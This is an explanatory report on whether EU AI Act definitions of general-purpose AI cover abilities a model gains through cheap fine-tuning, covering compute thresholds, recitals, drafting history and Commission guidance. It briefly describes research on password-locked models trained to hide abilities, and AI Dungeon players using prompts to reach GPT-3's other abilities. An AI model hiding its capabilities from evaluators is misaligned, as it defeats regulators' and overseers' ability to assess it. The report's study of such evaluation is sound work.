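# Legal definitions of general-purpose AI and abilities reachable through fine-tuning

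## Why does fine-tuning make it hard to define general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI models can do many different jobs, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written rules for the companies that develop them, and any such rule needs a test for which models it covers. That test is hard to write because a model's abilities can change after release. Someone else can train the model a little further, which engineers call fine-tuning, so that it does things the original did not.

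One good example is the smallest model in Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models for solving maths problems released in September 2024 by Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. On the family's download page, Qwen did "not recommend using this series of models for other tasks". About a year later, a team at the social-media company Sina Weibo trained the model further, mostly on public data, using about 3,900 hours of chip time, worth $7,800 at market rental rates. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 0.0 to 51.1, slightly above that of a much larger commercial model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 16.4 to 46.7.

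The science result needs some caution. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model that scores 16.4% is probably failing partly because its answers are not in the expected format. The retrained model also remained 20 to 40 points behind the leading models on that test. Still, a regulator who relied on the model's label in 2024 would have classified it as a mathematics model, and retraining that cost less than $8,000 made it competent at programming too.

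### Weights, training and compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, or parameters, which are adjusted during training. Most of a language model's training happens in pretraining, when the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the correct next token becomes more probable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe pretraining as building the model's general capabilities, and fine-tuning as a possible later step to specialise it.

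Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more selective set of data. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them alone and train a small addition. The best-known method for training such an addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If a table of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, of sizes 4,096 × r and r × 4,096, and trains only those. With r = 1, that makes 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% of the original table. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports substantial gains in a model with 32 billion parameters from a LoRA with r = 1.

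The training data may come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a usually stronger "teacher", either by matching the teacher's probabilities for each possible output or by fine-tuning on text the teacher generated. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that training on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was enough to recover much of the reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model. The same training did little for versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, or made them worse, so the gains from so little data depend a good deal on the student's existing abilities.

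Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer provides access to it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and share the result, and the developer cannot take the files back. A developer that offers a model only through an interface can refuse to allow fine-tuning, or sell it as a service and inspect the data that customers send. Qwen released its maths models with open weights and described the untuned versions as the better starting point for fine-tuning.

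Regulators usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions that the chips perform. For ordinary "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more to work out how each weight should change. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 1.54×10^9 × 1.8×10^13, or about 1.66×10^23 FLOP. The Commission does not name its examples, but these figures match the general model from which Qwen made its smallest maths model.

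Fine-tuning all the weights of that model on 100 million tokens, several hundred books' worth of text, would take 1/180,000 of the original compute. P is the same in both calculations and cancels out, which leaves 100 million divided by 18 trillion.

The Weibo team's run used much more compute than that because it included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at each problem and training strengthens the successful ones. For such cases the Commission offers a second formula, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed in use. The run took 3,900 chip-hours, which comes to about 7×10^21 FLOP at the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for a closely related chip. That is roughly 4% of the compute used to train the general model, and probably an overestimate,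 since reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy.

### What a model shows, what it hides and what it can learn

A model's score at release shows how it performs when prompted in a particular way, but the model may be able to do more. Bringing out this latent ability with better prompts, tools or light training is called elicitation. Fine-tuning can also teach a model abilities it did not have before. The two can look alike from the outside, since both turn a low score into a high one.

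Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the same maths model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as after training on a set of 1,209 problems. Another problem that worked well concerned wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already carry out nearly all the steps, and the answer used as the target was slightly wrong (12.8, where 12.7 is closer). One such problem could not teach a model that much mathematics, so the training must mostly have elicited abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model learning to put its answers in the right format. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that training on one example works only where the model is already well suited to the task.

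Prompting alone can fail to reveal abilities of this kind. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the abilities fully without the password. However, the researchers had hidden these abilities on purpose, and the method becomes unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations.

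Can one tell elicitation from teaching by measurement? Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting how much usable information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. Their quantity is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L(θ*)

For each of n training examples, ℓ is the model's "surprise" at the correct answer yᵢ to the input xᵢ (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer), measured just before the model trains on that example. L(θ*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. The total excess over this final level should stay small if an ability is latent, because surprise drops almost at once, and grow over many examples if training has to build the ability. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, and finds that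 eliciting a latent ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. Before a regulator can use the measure, however, someone has to pick a task and fine-tune the model on it.

In this report, a reachable ability is one that a model lacks or does not show at release, but does show after fine-tuning that costs little compared with its original training. The ability may be latent in the released model or newly taught. The Weibo model's programming skill is reachable, but how much of it was present before fine-tuning cannot be determined from its scores. For someone who wants the skill, the difference mainly affects the price. It may matter more to a lawyer, because a latent ability is arguably something the released model could already do, whereas a taught one looks more like the work of whoever did the fine-tuning.

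### How a specialist can hide breadth

Developers usually make a specialist model by fine-tuning a general one and rarely train a new one from scratch, according to *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math was made this way, and its test results show traces of its general origin. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the question-answering version of the smallest maths model scores 57.5 on the science and technology part of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. An earlier general Qwen model of about the same size scored 46.2.

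Unwanted skills can survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of artificial puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the ability to solve the first. Brief retraining often restored part of the ability to solve the second. The amount restored varied between networks, and an extra training penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero could remove the unwanted skill more thoroughly. The puzzles are very different from real language, so the experiment supports only the modest conclusion that narrowing a model does not by itself erase its other skills.

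Other specialised models were not derived from a general-purpose model but still adapt easily to new tasks. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, with no labels for other sounds. *Whisper-AT* (2023) nonetheless adapts the audio half of the network to label sounds in general. *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023) adapts Whisper to spot keywords, classify speakers' intent, recognise emotion and identify speakers. To transcribe speech from so many settings, a network presumably has to learn a lot about sound that is useful for other tasks.

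Fine-tuning can also add abilities to image and weather models. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes how light training taught the image generator Nano Banana Pro to perform a range of image-analysis tasks. The researchers mixed in the new data at a low ratio so that the model would keep its ability to make images, which means that a model can gain new abilities while keeping its old ones. Models trained on archives of atmospheric data can go on to forecast weather or air quality and to project climate, according to *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*.

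Fine-tuning Whisper for other tasks does not make it a general-purpose model in the everyday sense. Each resulting model, such as an emotion recogniser, is another narrow tool, even if ten of them are made from the same weights. Engineering cannot settle whether those shared weights should count as general, so a legal definition has to.

### Where a law can count reachable abilities

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the main example of a law that faces this problem. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going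 to change?* (2026).

A law can define a model partly by the abilities it could gain through fine-tuning. Researchers often define "foundation models" by adaptability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), for example, uses the term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The EU definition instead refers to the generality a model "displays" and the tasks it is "capable of" performing, and it is arguable whether this wording covers abilities that require fine-tuning. A definition based on adaptability would have to specify how adaptable a model must be, since almost any large network can be adapted to some task.

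Lawmakers can also use training compute as a proxy for ability. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. These thresholds reflect the abilities a model could gain through fine-tuning only indirectly, to the extent that heavily trained models also tend to adapt well. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows a model's actual abilities to override the 10^23 threshold in either direction.

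Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level. The Weibo run used roughly 4%, far below the threshold. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have also seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly modest datasets.

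Finally, a law can require the original developer to consider, before and after release, how others might modify the model. Williams and colleagues expect that some such duty will be necessary, although they accept that no developer can foresee every modification. In the EU, only providers of models in the stricter tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they must do so throughout the model's life. The developer of a specialist model that falls outside the definition of general-purpose AI has no such duty under these rules, whatever a user could later train the model to do.

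## Does the EU definition cover abilities that a model does not yet show?

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models apply only to models that meet the definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act. The current text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a model to display "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition does not mention fine-tuning, so whether it covers abilities that a model does not yet show depends on how these phrases are read.

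### The wording of Article 3(63)

"Displays" is in the present tense, and in ordinary English a thing displays a quality if an observer can see that quality now. Qwen's smallest maths model did not display any skill at programming before the Weibo team retrained it. But the definition requires a model to display generality, not a particular skill. A model that can answer questions about history, chemistry and law shows generality even if it is very bad at programming, so one ability reachable through fine-tuning will rarely decide whether a model meets the definition. The harder cases are models that have only narrow abilities at release but could gain many different ones through further training.

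The phrase "capable of" is looser. Someone who speaks Portuguese is capable of translating a Portuguese letter even if nobody ever hands her one, but someone who would need a year to learn the language is not, in the usual sense, though she is capable of learning it. On that usage, the definition covers abilities that a model has but does not show, such as those that Greenblatt and Roger hid behind a password, but not abilities that somebody would first have to teach it. This distinction is hard to apply to fine-tuning, which often draws out existing abilities and teaches new ones at the same time.

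The word "competently" sets a standard of quality that the definition does not spell out. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), a paper from when the Act was still being negotiated, explained why some such standard is necessary. A crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but would do it badly. The paper compared four ways of deciding whether a system is general: how many distinct tasks it could perform, how well it performs them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether abilities emerge as developers scale it up. In the final wording, "a wide range of distinct tasks" corresponds to the first and "competently" to the second, but no phrase refers specifically to adaptability or emergence.

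The EU definition counts the tasks a model can perform "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", for example as a download or through a programming interface. This choice affects a good deal how easily others can fine-tune the model. If abilities reachable through fine-tuning counted in practice, the same weights might be general-purpose as a download and narrow behind an interface, which is hard to reconcile with "regardless". One could reply that regulators should judge the weights as if everyone were free to train them, but that reads a lot into a phrase about methods of supply.

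The phrase "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" covers something that often happens after release, but integration does not require retraining. A company can build software around a model, such as a user interface, and leave the weights unchanged. An emotion recogniser could go into call-centre software, a car and a video game without gaining any new ability. The integration condition also applies in addition to the others, so a model that fits into many products but does only one job does not qualify.

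The definition ends with an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exception depends on how the model is used and whether it has reached the market, not on what it might learn. A company could therefore train a broad model and release only a narrowed version. The exception would cover the broad model as long as the company used it only for such work, and the released version would count as general-purpose only if it met the definition itself. Separately, Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A biology model might stay outside the Act on that ground even if a little training could make it much broader.

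### What the recitals add

EU laws begin with numbered recitals, which explain the articles that follow. Courts use them to interpret an article but not to override it. Three recitals deal with the definition.

Recital 97 bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", which suggests looking at what the model does. It also states that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", the only reference to fine-tuning in the three recitals. If fine-tuning produces a new model, the new abilities belong to that model, not to the original. This is probably the best textual argument against counting reachable abilities. However, "may" leaves room for fine-tuning that does not produce a new model, and the sentence concerns models that are already general-purpose, not a narrow model that fine-tuning turns into a general one.

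Recital 98 supports the opposite reading. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", "should be considered to display ..." and to perform many tasks competently. In self-supervised training, a model learns from data that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting the next word of a text. A regulator could apply this test without running the model. Size and training data are better evidence of what a model has had the chance to learn than of what it does when prompted, and the same is true of the Commission's later test of 10^23 FLOP.

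Qwen's smallest maths model seems to fit recital 98, because it has more than a billion parameters and started from a general model with a very large training set. Whisper does not fit, whatever its size, because OpenAI trained it on audio paired with text and not by self-supervision. Recital 98 therefore indirectly covers some abilities reachable through fine-tuning, but only for models with the right training history. It is also one indicator among others, since its wording is that the number of parameters "could" help determine generality. A very large model that can do only one thing would still have trouble meeting the article's requirement of many tasks.

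Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI models, because their flexible generation of text, audio, images or video "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". The phrase "readily accommodate" is the closest the Act's account of general-purpose models comes to describing adaptability. It certainly covers a model that a user can turn to new tasks by changing the prompt, but whether it covers a model that needs retraining first is less clear. The recital attributes the flexibility to generation that the model already performs.

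### How adaptability left the text

The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, relied heavily on each AI system's purpose, so it fitted systems without a fixed purpose poorly. In May 2022, during France's presidency of the Council, the member states' governments discussed a text that introduced a definition of general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

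The Council's position of December 2022 covered systems that the provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". This definition depended on the provider's intention and did not consider adaptation. Whisper would probably have counted as general-purpose, since speech recognition is one of the examples given. Uuk and colleagues thought the wording might even include linear regression, a method for fitting a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups considered their systems general-purpose under the draft and another 13% were unsure.

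Parliament instead borrowed the term "foundation model" from researchers at Stanford University. The researchers' 2021 definition, which the Italian site BioDiritto quotes, covers models trained on broad data that can be "adapted (e.g., fine-tuned)" to many tasks. By April 2023, a draft recital in *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) described algorithms designed for "generality and versatility of output". Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

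Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) quotes Parliament's definition of a foundation model. The model had to be trained on broad data at scale, be "designed for generality of output" and be one that "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks". (California's 2025 law on frontier models uses very similar wording.) Adaptability was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Qwen's maths model might well have failed the design condition. Parliament also kept a separate definition of general-purpose systems, which people could use in and adapt to applications the designers had not specifically intended. This definition did not require general design, so it would have been easier for an adaptable specialist model to meet.

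By 6 December 2023 the negotiators were working from *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), and the Act kept the term "general-purpose AI model". The table compares the two negotiating positions with the Act.

| Text | Source of generality | Adaptation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 (systems) | The provider intends "generally applicable functions" | Not mentioned | "integrated in a plurality of other AI systems" |
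| Parliament, June 2023 (foundation models) | Broad training data; "designed for generality of output" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, 2024 (general-purpose AI models) | "displays significant generality"; competent at many tasks | Not mentioned | "integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" |

The final definition seems to combine the Council's and Parliament's drafts. Its wording on integration resembles the Council's text, and its wording on generality resembles Parliament's, but it replaces Parliament's reference to adaptability with one to competent performance. Recitals 98 and 99 keep Parliament's word "distinctive", although the article uses "distinct".

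The lawmakers considered adaptability and removed it, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody should read it back in. The EU's Court of Justice does sometimes consider drafting history alongside a law's wording, context and purpose. But the deletion has more than one possible explanation. The negotiators may have rejected the idea, or they may have thought that "capable" already covered it. They may also have seen that the deleted term needed a limit. One of the proposals that Uuk and colleagues collected counted only tasks that a system could foreseeably carry out "without substantial modification".

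Uuk and colleagues, writing at the time, use "adapted" for prompting as well as fine-tuning. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and whose players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. Abilities that can be reached by prompting still clearly fall under "capable". If the deletion changed anything, it probably changed how the definition treats abilities that require further training.

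### Three ways to read the definition

One can judge a model as released, as elicited or as adaptable. Judging it as released means counting only what it does with ordinary prompts in the form the provider supplies. Judging it as elicited means also counting what better prompts, tools or perhaps light training would bring out. Judging it as adaptable means counting whatever cheap fine-tuning could add.

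Judging a model by the abilities it shows at release fits the word "displays" in the definition and is easy to administer. But a password-locked model would then count as narrow until someone typed the password, and a provider could avoid the rules by hiding abilities that customers could easily recover. This reading also fits poorly with recital 98, which treats a model's size and training as evidence of generality without mentioning test scores.

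The elicited reading gives "capable" its ordinary meaning and leaves less room for such tricks, but it is harder to apply when a little training improves a model's performance. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen's maths model on a single problem, its score on a mathematics test roughly doubled. Strictly speaking, the higher score belongs to a model with different weights, which might count as a new model under recital 97. But the training mostly elicited abilities that were already there, so the result is good evidence about the original model. It therefore seems sensible to let a regulator use fine-tuning to test what the released model could already do. The regulator would need a way to tell when training begins to teach an ability rather than reveal one, such as the measure of absorbed information that Donoway and colleagues propose.

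The main argument for taking a model's adaptability into account comes from the Act's purpose. Article 1 lists a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims. If anyone can remove a specialist model's limits as cheaply as the Weibo team did, those limits offer little protection. Reuse is also part of the reason for regulating models separately. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* quotes Parliament's proposed recital that each foundation model "can be reused in countless downstream" systems. Someone who retrains a specialist model to build on it may need documentation just as much as someone who builds on a general model.

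Article 1 also lists support for innovation, however, and recital 97 gives legal certainty as the reason for having a clear definition. A provider's duties begin when it places the model on the market, so it has to know by then whether the model qualifies. If abilities reachable through fine-tuning counted, Qwen would have had to predict what the Weibo team would later achieve. A model could also become general-purpose without anyone changing it, as fine-tuning methods improved. A limit on the cost or effort of fine-tuning would reduce this problem, but the Act contains no such limit for Article 3(63), so a court would have to invent one.

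The elicited reading therefore fits the text best. It would leave out Whisper's ability to label sounds in general, because researchers had to train the model to do this and no prompt would have brought the ability out. Only the adaptable reading would count it, and even then it is debatable whether labelling sounds, spotting keywords and recognising emotions add up to a "wide range" of tasks. The choice of reading matters less for Qwen's maths model, which had kept a good deal of its parent's knowledge of science. Recital 98 also favours treating that model as general-purpose.

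### Specialists made from general models

The European Commission addressed the second kind of case before its 2025 guidelines, in a set of questions and answers titled *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It explained that a model can be general even if it works only with text, audio, images or video, provided the medium is flexible enough. It added that developers may achieve generality with models they have "developed, fine-tuned, or otherwise modified to be particularly good at a specific task", so a model that excels at mathematics can still meet the definition.

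This answer supports the elicited reading more than the adaptable one. It concerns the breadth that remains after a model has been fine-tuned, so it would not cover a model that had lost its other abilities. The Commission also stated that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models". This seems slightly inconsistent with recital 97, which refers to "new models". Presumably a developer's own training steps belong to one model, while an outsider's fine-tuning may create another. If so, the same retraining could have different legal results depending on who did it.

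In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, the legal scholars and computer scientists Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view through a different argument. They classify models mainly by how developers built them. On their account, a general-purpose model is trained by self-supervision, usually has billions of parameters, and has no specific task beyond the one that self-supervision requires. This training gives the model an internal representation of its data that is useful for many tasks, and most later steps do not remove it. A general-purpose model that someone fine-tunes to make predictions therefore remains general-purpose, at least for the purposes of their argument. They do not interpret Article 3(63), and they are sceptical of rules aimed at models, preferring rules about particular uses.

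By contrast, developers usually rebuild task-specific models from scratch for a new task. Whisper doesn't fit this description well, because researchers have reused it for several other tasks. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) makes much the same distinction in *General-purpose AI models*, where its example of a specialised model is one trained to find faults in components on a production line. Classifying models by their origins is fairly easy and would include most specialised models that were adapted from general ones, but it would miss models that were built for a narrow task and turned out to be adaptable.

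Whether a model counts as general-purpose matters less for open-weight specialists, which are the easiest to fine-tune. The Commission notes that the duties to document a model for regulators and downstream providers do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with their weights, architecture and usage information public, unless they pose systemic risk. If Qwen's maths model met those conditions and was classified as general-purpose, Qwen would mainly have to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but it would not have to find out what other people could train the model to do.

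### The 2026 amendment and the courts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left its definition of general-purpose AI unchanged. In Article 3, it changed the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of two classes of smaller company. Little can be inferred from the unchanged definition of general-purpose AI, because the regulation made targeted amendments, mostly to other parts of the Act.

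One of its new provisions does show how a law can cover what a system could be made to do. It prohibits certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies where generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or where the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The last phrase gives a court a test to apply when a user has altered the system, although it leaves open whether a short fine-tuning run is "significant". Article 3(63) has no comparable phrase. This difference is only weak evidence against the adaptable reading, because the prohibition came two years later and concerns finished systems.

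Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the definition for the whole EU, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind it. When the wording was nearly final, the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warned that the definition could cover a wide variety of technologies and might lead to appeals before the Court. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so a judgment on Article 3(63) will probably not come soon.

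## How is generality judged in practice, and where do specialist models fall?

Article 3(63) does not state how many tasks make a "wide range", or how well a model must perform them. When companies release a model, they need to know whether the rules cover it, probably long before a court interprets the definition. The European Commission therefore offered a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, four researchers proposed testing a model's abilities instead.

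The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and promises to assess each case individually. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has already begun enforcement and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have checked the criteria by now.

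The text seems not to have changed since 2025. In May 2026 the download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version, and the law firm update Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the threshold on 30 July 2026. (Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake.)

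### Why compute stands in for generality

General-purpose models have so many uses that the European Commission thought it could not precisely list the tasks such a model must perform. It also wanted a test that many companies, including small ones, could apply without much work. Developers can estimate training compute fairly easily, and it combines the two quantities in recital 98, number of parameters and amount of training data.

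The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from the recital's figure of a billion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model of that size reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, a fairly normal amount for a recent small language model. The Commission's eight worked examples range from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP, but they match the recital only roughly. One has 3.8 billion parameters but falls just below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another exceeds the threshold with only 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital's figure, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

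The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison *EU Commission* (2025). Its early list of examples included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained these purely for research. The Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. It therefore based the final threshold on whom it wanted to regulate as well as on evidence about when models become general. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

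A compute threshold alone would also include very large models that do only one thing, so the criterion has a condition about output. The European Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It counts computer code as text and speech as audio. It accepts that image and video generators usually have narrower abilities, but includes those that work from text because they can produce such varied pictures. A model that generates only DNA sequences would presumably fail this condition, however much compute its developer used, although the guidelines do not cover this case.

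A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it exceptionally has both qualities. The guidelines do not explain how to measure either quality, so anyone who relies on these exceptions must still interpret the undefined phrases in Article 3(63).

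The exception for models below the threshold could matter for distillation. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which excludes the training of a teacher model. A small student model could therefore learn broad abilities from a strong teacher while using less than 10^23 FLOP for its own training. When a developer makes a specialist by fine-tuning a general model, the original pretraining should count because it updated the same parameters. The annex explicitly includes this inherited training only for the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission also treats everything a provider does after pretraining as development of the same model.

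In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission raises the possibility of using benchmarks in future, but it may be slow to change its approach. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating a compute threshold from 2023, apparently the one for systemic risk, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

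### The Commission's own specialists

The guidelines give eight examples of specialist models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission concludes that none of them is general-purpose, provided that it can competently perform only the narrow set of tasks its developer trained it for.

| Task | Does the model meet the compute criterion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes | It generates text |
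| Reading text aloud | Yes | It generates speech |
| Making music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | Sung lyrics count as speech |
| Making sound effects | Yes | It can generate speech, but badly |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes | It generates images |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | It generates images |
| Playing chess or video games | No | It has none of the listed kinds of output |
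| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | It has none of the listed kinds of output |

The chess and weather models fail the criterion because of their output, and their narrow abilities confirm the result. The transcriber meets the criterion, so its provider has to rely on the exception. In practice this puts more of a burden on the transcriber's provider, who needs some evidence that the model cannot do much else. (The two image examples are slightly odd. The criterion covers text-to-image models, but an upscaler starts from another image. The Commission treats it as meeting the criterion anyway, and the outcome is the same.)

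The sound-effects model is the most relevant example for abilities reachable through fine-tuning. It can already speak, but what it says becomes inconsistent over a short conversation, and the European Commission does not count this as competent. A developer might well be able to improve this ability with some further training. The Commission does not consider how much training that would take, and it does not mention retraining in its other examples either. In each case it considers what the model "can" do after the training it has had.

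The Commission's compute threshold partly accounts for abilities a model could reach through fine-tuning, since a heavily trained model has usually learned a good deal that its developer never tried to elicit. The exception for specialist models does not account for these abilities, because it depends only on the tasks a model performs competently now.

### If the specialist could cheaply be retrained

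If a company released the transcriber with open weights and other people retrained it for new tasks, as researchers have done with OpenAI's Whisper, the original transcriber would still not be general-purpose under the guidelines. Each retrained version would qualify only if it was itself broad.

Fine-tuning can add fewer abilities to a weather model. With further training it might forecast air quality or project climate, but these tasks are close to its original one. Its weights contain little that would help it write an essay, so teaching it to write one would probably cost about as much as training a new model. Essay writing is therefore not a reachable ability in any useful sense, and the Commission loses little by ignoring it.

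The risk of overlooking reachable abilities is greater for specialist models that learned from broad data, and Qwen's smallest maths model is a better example than either of these. The compute criterion works fairly well in this case. The maths model meets it, despite being labelled as a narrow tool, because it generates text and the general model Qwen made it from had already passed the compute threshold. Qwen would have to argue that the model exceptionally lacks generality, which would be difficult given its good score on a broad science exam.

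If the transcriber's own developer later broadened its abilities, they would presumably have to assess it again, because its status depends on what it can do. The guidelines have a separate rule for outsiders, the one-third criterion, but the Commission wrote it for people who modify models that are already general-purpose.

### Testing abilities directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to help put the Act's rules on general-purpose models into practice. One resulting paper, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes replacing the proxy with a test that measures what a model can do in several areas of thinking and combines the results. The paper does not represent the Commission's position.

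Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which two of them had earlier helped to draw up from work on human and artificial intelligence, and choose four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

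The researchers accept that a different selection would be defensible. Theirs suits models that work with language and leaves out visual processing, planning and physical movement, among others. They allow a model to show its competence in any one medium, such as speech, if the test exists in that medium.

Before any testing, the evaluator excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether spoken, written or given as a few worked examples. This step alone would remove most of the Commission's examples of specialist models. A weather model takes in measurements and produces a forecast, and nobody can ask it to do anything else. A model that only transcribes speech would respond to a spoken request for a poem by transcribing the request.

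For the models that remain, the researchers recommend a set of questions called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, assembled its 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. They also wrote 18 scoring guides, most of which cover one ability or field of knowledge. Each guide rates how much of something a question demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. For example, a question about where a child will look for a marble that someone else has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

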